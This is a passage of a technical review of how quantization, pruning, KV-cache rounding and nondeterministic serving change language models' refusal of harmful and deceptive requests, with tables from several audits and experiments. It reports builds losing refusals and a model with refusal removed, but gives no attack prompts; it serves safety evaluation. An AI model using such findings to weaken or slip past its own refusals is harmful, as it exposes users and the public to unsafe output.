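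Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, saw the same problem in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Plain 4-bit rounding raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the 4-bit version's replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. One reply only repeated variations on the word "insinuating". If the judge counted many of the repetitive replies as compliance, the true rise was smaller.

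Their results for the larger Qwen3-4B are easier to interpret, because it stayed coherent at 4 bits. They gave each build 300 requests to help with deception and 300 clearly unsafe requests from a test called SORRY-Bench:

| Build of Qwen3-4B | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.3% | 11.0% |
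| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 53.7% | 19.0% |

Compliance with unsafe requests rose in one 4-bit build and fell in the other. Compliance with deceptive requests rose in every build, most of all under plain 4-bit rounding. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deceptive requests are more sensitive because they are subtler and often morally grey, while unsafe requests are more severe. This would fit the theory if logit margins are smaller on morally grey requests, but they didn't measure the margins.

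According to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on tests in eight languages, quantized models still refused harmful requests but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. That figure doesn't measure how much quantization changed the models' behaviour.

### Judges, chance and single builds

Many of these differences are small enough that whether they look trivial or worrying can depend on how the replies are judged. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna and its 4-bit builds on 56 questions about harmful topics. Both builds complied more often than the original by all three methods of judging, but the size of the increase varied. By human labels, the original complied with 33.9% of the questions, the AWQ build with 44.6% (six more replies) and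 the GPTQ build with 39.3% (three more). A program that looked for refusal phrases found nine more for AWQ and seven more for GPTQ. A GPT model that counted only full compliance found one more for each.

Agnihotri and colleagues also used two judges for SORRY-Bench. With the judge used for the table above, the original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of requests and the plain 4-bit build with 19.0%, an increase of 4.3 points. With SORRY-Bench's own judge and a different set of the benchmark's prompts, the original complied with 35.9% and the 4-bit build with 44.1%, an increase of 8.2 points.

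Small shifts can also come from the choice of prompts. Suppose that, out of *n* prompts, a build fulfils f₁ that the original refused and refuses f₂ that the original fulfilled. Then

shift in refusal rate = (f₂ − f₁) / n

standard error ≈ √(f₁ + f₂) / n

The 4.3-point result comes from 13 more compliant replies among 300. If 28 labels changed to compliance and 15 to refusal, the standard error is 2.2 points and the result is borderline. If 53 changed to compliance and 40 to refusal, the standard error is 3.2 points and the shift could easily be chance. The 11-point rise in deception is harder to attribute to chance. Even with 80 changes to compliance and 47 to refusal, it would be nearly three standard errors from zero.

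The formula only covers uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Results can also vary between builds, and the audits usually test only one build for each combination of model, method and bit-width. Another person running GPTQ on different sample text would get a model with different rounding errors, and it might refuse more or less often. We therefore can't tell which method is safer from the fact that Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B loses 22.7 points and the GPTQ build 20.9. Such a comparison also can't separate the effect of quantization from that of any equally large change to the weights, which is why Kaya used matched perturbations.

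Most of the evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and it may not apply to the much larger models that companies serve. Several of the audits, including those by Kadadekar and by Prasad and Pal, are preprints, so they may not have gone through peer review.

### Rounding intermediate values

Research on the KV cache does include larger models. This cache stores intermediate values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for each new token. Serving software can quantize the cache to save memory without changing the weights file.

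Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied by up to four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them and still saved much memory.

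*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* covers seven ways of rounding or simplifying a model's activations and reports weaker safety across ten models. Two users with the same build could therefore see different refusal rates for as long as their providers' settings differed.

### Q-resafe: measuring and repairing the loss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, both measured the loss of refusals and tried to reverse it. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of a set of harmful requests, and Gemma-7B-Instruct with 9.2%. Chen and colleagues then quantized the models by four methods. The next table gives the rates for Llama, with harmless conversations as the sample text for the methods that need it. The last column gives the rates after their repair:

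| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Rounding probably didn't cause all of this loss. With evenly spaced levels, the steps at 8 bits are seventeen times finer than at 4 bits, yet AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA did almost as badly at 8 bits as at 4. As used here, these three methods also train the model further, and even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals in an unquantized model. The further training is therefore a likely cause of much of the loss at 8 and 4 bits. Below 4 bits the loss grows quickly, as expected from rounding.

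The sample text also made a large difference. When ten harmful examples replaced the harmless ones, the three methods that involve training produced 4-bit builds of Llama that complied with 71% to 85% of requests. Someone who collected sample text carelessly could conceivably include such examples by accident.

For AWQ, which involves no such training, Chen and colleagues ran a second test with sampling settings that tend to break refusals. The 4-bit build of Llama complied with as many as 42.4% of requests, compared with 25.1% for the original under the same settings, so quantization added about 17 points. At another setting it added about 7, from 29.8% to 37.1%. The original's 0.3% comes from the ordinary test and is not comparable with these figures.

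The repair works as follows:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one.
2. Treat the original's reply to each prompt as the better of the two.
3. Train the quantized model to prefer the better replies, using a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO).
4. Change only the weights that most affect those replies, and update the list of such weights as training goes on.

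Q-resafe reduced compliance with harmful requests from about 42% to 2.4% in the 4-bit QLoRA build of Llama, and from 16.9% to 1.6% in the LLM-QAT build. Scores on a conversation test didn't suffer. Ordinary DPO on all the weights did about as well, with 2.4% and 1.5%, but took 3.8 and 9.6 hours of computing, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe. Training on the better replies seems to restore the refusals, and choosing which weights to update mainly saves time.

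Chen and colleagues also tried a version for AWQ without any training. They identified the weights that matter most for safety, kept them at 16 bits and rounded only the others. At the setting where AWQ had done worst, compliance fell from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the original model's rate. This suggests that rounding those weights caused the increase. However, the paper selects 60% of the weights by default. If it did so here, the file would average about 11 bits per weight, and it would be unsurprising that leaving most weights unrounded removed most of the effect.

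### Pruning

Recent work on pruning finds losses at least as consistent as those from quantization. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines depth pruning, which removes whole layers of a model rather than setting scattered weights to zero. Pruning lowered the refusal rate in every model family, from between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts to between 29% and 51%. Random flips between refusing and complying would only push the rate toward 50%, so they cannot explain the drop to 29%.

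These figures come from a program that matches refusal phrases. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 240 replies without knowing which model had written them, and the program's results matched 92% of the labels. It slightly undercounted refusals, but not nearly enough to explain the fall. The models are small, though, and removing entire layers is a much cruder change than rounding to 4 bits.

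People usually retrain a model after pruning it to recover lost abilities, and the choice of training text determines which refusals return. In one study, the original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model with some safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. An automatic procedure chose a different mix without safety examples, and the model retrained on it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Many users might well prefer this model because it refuses fewer harmless requests.

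How much pruning weakens refusal also depends on which parts of the model it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that skips some of a model's computation as it runs but protects the parts that matter for refusal when a prompt looks harmful. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B all refused more jailbreaks with this protection than without it. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher for the same amount of computation.

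Pruning can also make a model refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), researchers removed weights to discourage unsafe replies, and the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. This change was deliberate, so it isn't an example of unintended variation.

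## Experiments on why a quantized model refuses more or less

Some 4-bit builds refuse less than their originals and others refuse more, and the audits did not establish why. Any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding may push a given model the same way. All 4-bit builds of that model should then shift together, and people choosing among them would find little difference in refusal. Alternatively, the change may depend on the particular rounding error in each file, so two builds of one model could differ from each other as much as from the original. Kaya tested this by disturbing the same models with errors of equal size but different patterns.

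### Measuring a shift

The study uses three chat models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya made most of the builds with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Its default 4-bit build takes the weights in groups of 64 and rounds each one to the nearest available value.

In the "forced start" test, the build receives one of 562 harmful requests with a reply that has already begun to comply, and the test checks whether it continues into harmful content. In the "free start" test, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply. Decoding is greedy, and replies stop at 128 tokens.

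A language model judged whether each reply complied with the prompt. Kaya also labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them.

In each paired comparison, both builds receive the same prompts, and the statistical test uses only the prompts where their labels differ. If quantization only adds noise to borderline replies, about as many labels should change towards compliance as away from it. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

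### Label flips without a shift

Running the original twice on 100 prompts gave identical text every time for both models checked, so differences between builds came from their weights. Even 8-bit rounding, which hardly affects how well a model predicts text, changed most replies. These are the forced-start results by the judge's labels:

| Model | 8-bit: replies identical to original | 8-bit: labels flipped | 8-bit: shift (points) | 4-bit: labels flipped | 4-bit: shift (points) |
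|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts is significant. The 4-bit Llama build flipped 104 labels, with no net change. A reward model in *The Vulnerability Window* similarly changed 2.68% of its decisions, while its score fell by only 0.34 points.

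These results suggest that some labels are more likely to flip than others. The original Qwen 2.5 3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of the prompts. If every label had been equally likely to flip, flipping 9.6% of them would have raised that rate by about 6 points, but it rose by 0.7 points. The flips must be concentrated among borderline prompts, where labels can change in either direction. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found this concentration directly in one decision model. The 16.3% of questions with the lowest confidence in the original model accounted for 90% of the flips in a 4-bit GGUF build and all of the flips in an 8-bit one.

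With sampling turned on, an individual user would hardly notice the switch to 4 bits. Two forced-start runs of the original Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original differed from a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the forced start, 4-bit rounding made Qwen 2.5 3B continue into harmful content more often. By the judge's labels, the rate rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2% (95% interval for the increase 2.8 to 9.8 points). The increase was 11.0 points by the labels of a second judge, Llama Guard, and 19.4 points by the human labels.

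The direction of this shift is much more certain than its size. The judge often missed harm in replies that the length limit cut off just as they began to comply, and Kaya thinks this is why the human estimate is larger. But the human estimate is also based on few replies. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge gave the two replies different labels, and found that only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful in 34 of them and only the original model's in 9. Those pairs contribute about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from small samples of the other pairs. In one sample, 25 pairs represent the 393 in which the judge found neither reply harmful, so a single pair can change the estimate by 2.8 points. The estimate's 95% interval is 6.0 to 33.4 points.

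Llama 3.2 3B shifted the other way, towards refusal, but only in the free start. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build fulfilled 34.8%, with 54 labels flipping towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. The 8-bit build's rate fell by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

Kaya had first seen the Llama shift, of 14.5 points, on 200 other prompts and then tested it on the 400 new ones. The second test was necessary because a shift on the first set could shrink on new prompts. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first set but by only 3.8 on the second, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

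The 4-bit Llama build's refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2% on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but hardly changed on ordinary harmless requests. The extra refusals seem to come from the style of the prompt rather than from the build being better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory, however, and only 22 labels flipped.

The forced and free starts also used different prompts. When Kaya forced the start of the replies to the jailbreak prompts, neither Qwen 2.5 3B nor Llama shifted, so Llama's shift appears only when the model writes the opening itself. It is unclear how much of Qwen's shift depends on the opening and how much on the prompts. Either way, a build can shift consistently on one kind of request and not at all on another.

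### Shuffling, reversing and scaling the error

To find out what caused the two shifts, Kaya subtracted the original weights *W* from the rounded ones to get the rounding error *E*, and then built 16-bit models with altered versions of *E*. The next table follows the earlier example, a weight of 0.234 that rounds to 0.2, through each version, with the resulting shift in harmful or compliant replies:

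| Version | The weight 0.234 becomes | Qwen 2.5 3B, forced start (points) | Llama 3.2 3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | 0.200 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error, stored at 16 bits | 0.200 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Errors shuffled within each group (3 versions) | 0.234 plus another weight's error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors of the same overall size (3 versions) | 0.234 plus a random number | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
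| Mirrored error | 0.268 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | 0.217 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | 0.166 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Storing the same error at 16 bits reproduced both shifts, so neither the 4-bit file format nor the software that reads it was responsible.

Shuffling keeps the error values in each group but assigns them to different weights. The random versions keep only the overall size of the error in each row of weights. The shifts in these six models averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and both intervals include zero. If the size of the error determined the direction of the shift, all six should have moved the same way as the real build. Undirected flips also can't account for Qwen's rise towards 50%, since the random errors would then have produced a similar rise.

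The mirrored version reverses the sign of every error. General damage to the model should have much the same effect in either direction, whereas an effect of the specific pattern should reverse. If *a* is the multiple of the error that one adds to the weights, a simple approximation is

shift(a) ≈ αa + βa²

α = [shift(1) − shift(−1)] / 2

β = [shift(1) + shift(−1)] / 2

Only the α part of the shift reverses when the error is reversed; the β part stays the same. For Qwen, α is 4.6 points and β is 1.6. For Llama, α is −7.0 and β is −3.3, so up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general response to disturbance. Neither mirrored model alone differs significantly from its original, but α is clearly different from zero for both Qwen and Llama. In the half and double versions, the shift grows roughly in proportion to the error, which is consistent with these results.

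These results don't establish that rounding errors have a special effect on refusal. The six shuffled and random versions of Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, more than twice what the choice of prompts would produce. The real build is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so it could be a large but not extraordinary draw from the same distribution. Qwen's real build stands out more, at about 2.8, but six versions give only a rough estimate of the spread. The shuffled versions of Llama also shift by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real build's shift, so the set of error values in each group may matter as well as their arrangement.

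The experiment shows that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses more or less. Rounding a model to 4 bits resembles drawing one disturbance at random from many possible ones, which then stays in the file. The shift in refusals is therefore persistent variation, though only on the kind of prompt where it appears. Quantizing the same model with another method amounts to a new draw.

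### Why likelihood and bits per weight missed the shifts

People often check a quantized model by measuring how much probability it gives to ordinary text. Kaya measured the loss of log-likelihood per token on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen 2.5 3B: likelihood loss | Qwen 2.5 3B: shift (points) | Llama 3.2 3B: likelihood loss | Llama 3.2 3B: shift (points) |
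|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format) | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 5.0 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

The number of bits per weight doesn't by itself explain the shifts in refusal. Three builds of Llama all have 4.5 bits per weight, yet their shifts range from −10.3 to +1.0 points. The GGUF build of Qwen showed no significant shift, and its few extra bits don't explain this, because an mlx-lm build with 5 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. A larger loss in likelihood didn't always mean a larger shift either, since the Qwen build with the largest loss hardly shifted.

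Likelihood loss doesn't indicate whether a quantized model will refuse more or less. The mirrored version of Qwen lost almost as much likelihood as the real build (0.131, compared with 0.144), but its estimated shift had the opposite sign. The measure also averages over every token of harmless replies, whereas refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of replies to a much smaller class of prompts.

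Small errors are especially easy to miss with a likelihood check. Halving the error in Qwen cut the likelihood loss to about a quarter, as expected if the loss grows with the square of the error, but cut the shift in behaviour only by about half. In Llama, half the error reduced likelihood by only 0.005 but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. No common quantizer produces that half-error model, but the result shows that a model can pass a likelihood check and still have a different refusal rate from the original.

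Other quality measures can also be poor guides to how quantization changes refusal. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, AWQ lowered an instruction-following score by 5.7 points and plain 4-bit rounding lowered it by only 1.0, but the plainly rounded model complied with more unsafe requests than the AWQ model did.

Comparing the error patterns doesn't help much to explain the shifts. GPTQ's error in Llama has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the default build's (0 would mean unrelated), and its shift is about half as large. MXFP4's error is nearly unrelated to the default build's (0.07), but its shift is larger and in the same direction.

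### Looking for a cause in the refusal direction

Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Rounding could rotate this direction away from the original model's. It could also leave the direction unchanged but shift the model's activations along it, towards or away from refusal.

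Kaya measured movement along the refusal direction just before the model continued or began its reply. In the forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen 2.5 3B moved away from refusal by 0.80 units and its mirrored version moved towards refusal by 0.13, as one would predict from their behaviour. But a build with random errors moved by 0.66 units and the MXFP4 build by 0.61, and neither became more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit build moved further from refusal (1.42 units), but its behaviour didn't change.

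Llama fits the prediction only weakly. Its 4-bit build moved towards refusal by 0.13 units, while its compliance fell by 10.3 points. The version with double the error refused most but moved away from refusal. Across 14 builds, movement along the refusal direction had a correlation of −0.54 with compliance. Rounding evidently disturbs the refusal direction, but the size of that disturbance is a poor predictor of how often a build will comply.

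Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured whether quantization turns the refusal direction and reported cosines above 0.99 between the original and quantized directions. Both of their quantization methods, including AWQ, used 8 bits, so the result is weak evidence about 4-bit builds. Kadadekar reported cosines above 0.97 for 4-bit builds.

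Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that such figures need a baseline, because two estimates of the same direction from different prompts won't agree perfectly. Their expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d

Here *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *d* is the number of activation values, and ρ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each kind. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 89 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.982. So a cosine of 0.98 between the original and a quantized build could come from the choice of prompts alone if the two estimates used different prompts.

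Varshney then compared each quantized version with its own baseline. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, and no turn was detectable. At 4 bits it was 0.9647, below that version's baseline of 0.9803 by more than twice the baseline's spread. The direction had turned by about 15 degrees, so a cosine "above 0.97" doesn't rule out a change. The turn's effect on behaviour is unknown because Varshney withheld the refusal rates, as nobody had checked the refusal counter against human labels.

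Quantizing the KV cache can also disturb the refusal direction. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the 3-bit cache error lay along that direction at one vulnerable layer, and found 7.50 units in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.91 in Mistral 7B. Most of the gap arises because Qwen's total error at that layer was about 4.5 times Mistral's. The researchers connect the error along the refusal direction to the collapse of refusals in Qwen, but a comparison of two models can't establish the connection.

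### Reading danger recognition before the reply

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tried a broader internal measurement. They estimate which words a model has ready to use just before it writes its first token. In each layer, they take the 100 highest-ranked tokens and count how many are on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They use 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming.

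The main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means that the model's internal safety words don't separate the two kinds, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly. Prosvirnin and colleagues calculate a similar score, ComplAUC, from words associated with compliance, and combine the two:

Safety Headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

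At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by about 0.01 or less in all six models. The 4-bit results were uneven:

| Model | SafetyAUC at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change in Safety Headroom at 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
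| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.086 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the method can reveal damage before it shows up in replies, and they recommend holding back a build whose headroom has clearly fallen. But no model gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, and Qwen3-1.7B, which lost the most headroom, gave slightly fewer. The loss might matter on harder prompts, but the study didn't test that.

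Polite refusals contain helpful-sounding words, so a change in refusal style can look like a greater willingness to comply. A model can also distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones without refusing the dangerous ones. The model with extra safety training separates the two very well, but the grader scored about a third of its replies to dangerous prompts as harmful, perhaps because it offers alternatives instead of refusing outright.

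Rounding may partly erase a small deliberate edit to the weights. In the last row, SafetyAUC rose from 0.593 to 0.679 after the model with its refusal removed was rounded to 4 bits. However, its measured refusal rate stayed at zero, so any recovery was internal.

### Two AWQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B

Kaya found no significant change in compliance for the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B, which rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −3.0 to +4.8). In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of an AWQ build of the same model fell by 22.7 points. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could help explain the different results.

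Kaya made one file with mlx-lm and its default sample text, and Kadadekar made the other with AutoAWQ, so their rounding errors differ. A large gap between two builds is plausible, since builds of Llama in Kaya's study ranged from 16.0 points less compliant to 2.5 points more. Still, even the most compliant model with random errors gained only 6.5 points in compliance, so a 23-point loss of refusal would be far larger than any Kaya observed in Llama.

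The prompts differ too. Kaya used only jailbreak prompts in this test, while Kadadekar also included plainly harmful requests. A build's refusal rate could stay the same on one kind of prompt and change on the other, as the forced and free starts showed.

The third difference is how refusals were measured. The 22.7-point figure seems to come from Kadadekar's phrase matcher, which counts a reply as a lost refusal if it declines in unusual words or turns into gibberish. Kaya's judge would count neither as compliance. Correcting for this could shrink the gap but probably wouldn't remove it, because the build stayed in the same danger category when Claude relabelled the replies.

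Kaya found no significant shift in 4-bit GGUF builds, and the largest change Kadadekar's judge measured in such builds was 2.7 points. The studies' results differ for GPTQ as well as AWQ. Kaya's GPTQ build of Llama became less compliant, while Kadadekar's lost 20.9 points of refusal. If the prompts or the measure were the main cause, one might expect the GGUF results to differ too. The differences therefore more likely come from something particular to Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, either their rounding errors or the way the software presented prompts to them. Running both AWQ files on the same prompts, with the same chat format and judge, would help to separate these explanations.

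## Experiments with identical weights on different serving stacks

The serving stack can change a model's replies even under greedy decoding. Several experiments have kept the weights fixed and varied only the load, the hardware or the number format to measure how often the text changes and whether the model's refusals change too.

### Why server load changes a reply

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying replies, which is that the processor's many cores finish their additions in an unpredictable order, so the rounding differs each time. Some operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it writes text. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would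 therefore give exactly the same replies.

However, each user controls only one of those requests, and the server's software chooses the order of addition partly by the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the software splits the sum between two cores so that neither is idle. If it contains four, there is enough work for every core, and one core adds all four numbers in sequence. Suppose the numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits:

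one request: (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

four requests: ((1230 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1230

The user's request gets a different total because three other requests arrived at the same moment. Only the number and length of the requests can change the order of addition. The content of the other three has no effect because their numbers never enter the user's sums, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* (2026).

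Servers can also vary the calculation by cutting a long prompt into chunks, or by reusing stored intermediate values when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits computed from scratch with logits computed from reused values. For Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used serving program, only 3 of 14 pairs matched exactly. A user's logits can therefore depend on whether somebody else recently sent a prompt that begins the same way.

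### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The 992 replies must have split many more times after that, because otherwise the most common reply would have appeared far more often.

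Gond and colleagues ran a similar test with more prompts. They sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that requests shared batches. Each reply was 512 tokens long. In the 80 requests whose results they plotted, the two replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first differing token, most pairs had few matching tokens.

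Since refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, this long agreement at the start suggests that batching seldom changes whether a model refuses.

### Making a server batch-invariant

A batch-invariant server has to add each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the load. To achieve this, Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalization (which rescales the intermediate values), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, it was enough to divide up the work the same way at every batch size.

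Attention was harder because a long text has to be divided among several cores to keep the calculation fast. Ordinary software sets the number of pieces according to the load, so it might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces, so that 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. After it had rewritten all three operations, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

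vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now offer modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each with Qwen3-8B. In its normal mode, SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs in a single test. In its deterministic mode, it always gave one.

These modes don't work equally well for every model. Qin and colleagues ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, and counted how often the complete set of logits matched to the last bit:

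| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B: matches out of 296 | Gemma 3 4B: matches out of 296 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

The vLLM and SGLang results in the table use the same attention program, FlashAttention 3. Some layers of Gemma 3 attend only to nearby tokens, and the length of the longest text in the batch determines whether the program enforces that limit. One long request can therefore change how the program processes short ones in the same batch.

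Qin and colleagues' serving program, Vosti, makes every choice about how to calculate before the first request arrives. They prove formally that load can't affect the logits if the compiler and hardware behave as expected. In all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, Vosti's logits matched to the last bit. This test is stricter than most users need, since a difference in the last bit of a logit changes a token only when the logit margin is tiny.

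### The cost of identical replies

Fixing the order of addition slows a server down, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Estimates of the slowdown vary greatly, and the lowest comes from *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a serving system with specially written deterministic code.

| Source | What it measured | Ordinary serving | Deterministic serving |
|---|---|---|---|
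| Thinking Machines | Time for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 with better attention code |
| LMSYS | Time for 256 requests, SGLang | – | 24% to 55% longer |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second for 11 requests, SGLang | 931 | 415 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time for one token in each of 32 replies | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| *EigenAI* | Time to reply | – | about 1.8% longer |

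LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for the two faster attention programs it tested. The *EigenAI* figure comes from its developers and applies to one generation of processors, so it may not hold for a busy public server.

In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a reproducible reply, but that request slowed down all the others in its batch. They propose generating replies at full speed and then rechecking the tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back.

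Zhao and colleagues found a different shortcut, based on the fact that most ordinary calculations give a request the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size stays the same. Their server, Vosti, therefore fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests while writing replies, and processes each new prompt separately. A step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant code took 32.6 with this method. Vosti also writes replies 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than vLLM's default.

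Gond and colleagues suspect that the slowdown from deterministic modes is why people mostly use them for debugging and verification. LMSYS recommends its own deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Hardware, batch size and number format

Changing the machine has a similar effect to changing the load. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They describe the experiment in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

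Replies diverged far less often in a more precise number format. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, over 90% of the BF16 replies to a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) differed at some point between configurations. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps far more digits, only 2.2% did.

In one example, the model's top choices for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is exactly the gap between neighbouring BF16 values for logits from 16 to 32, so one step of rounding was enough to produce the virtual tie.

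The next table gives the standard deviations across the twelve configurations in BF16. AIME'24 is a competition with 30 problems:

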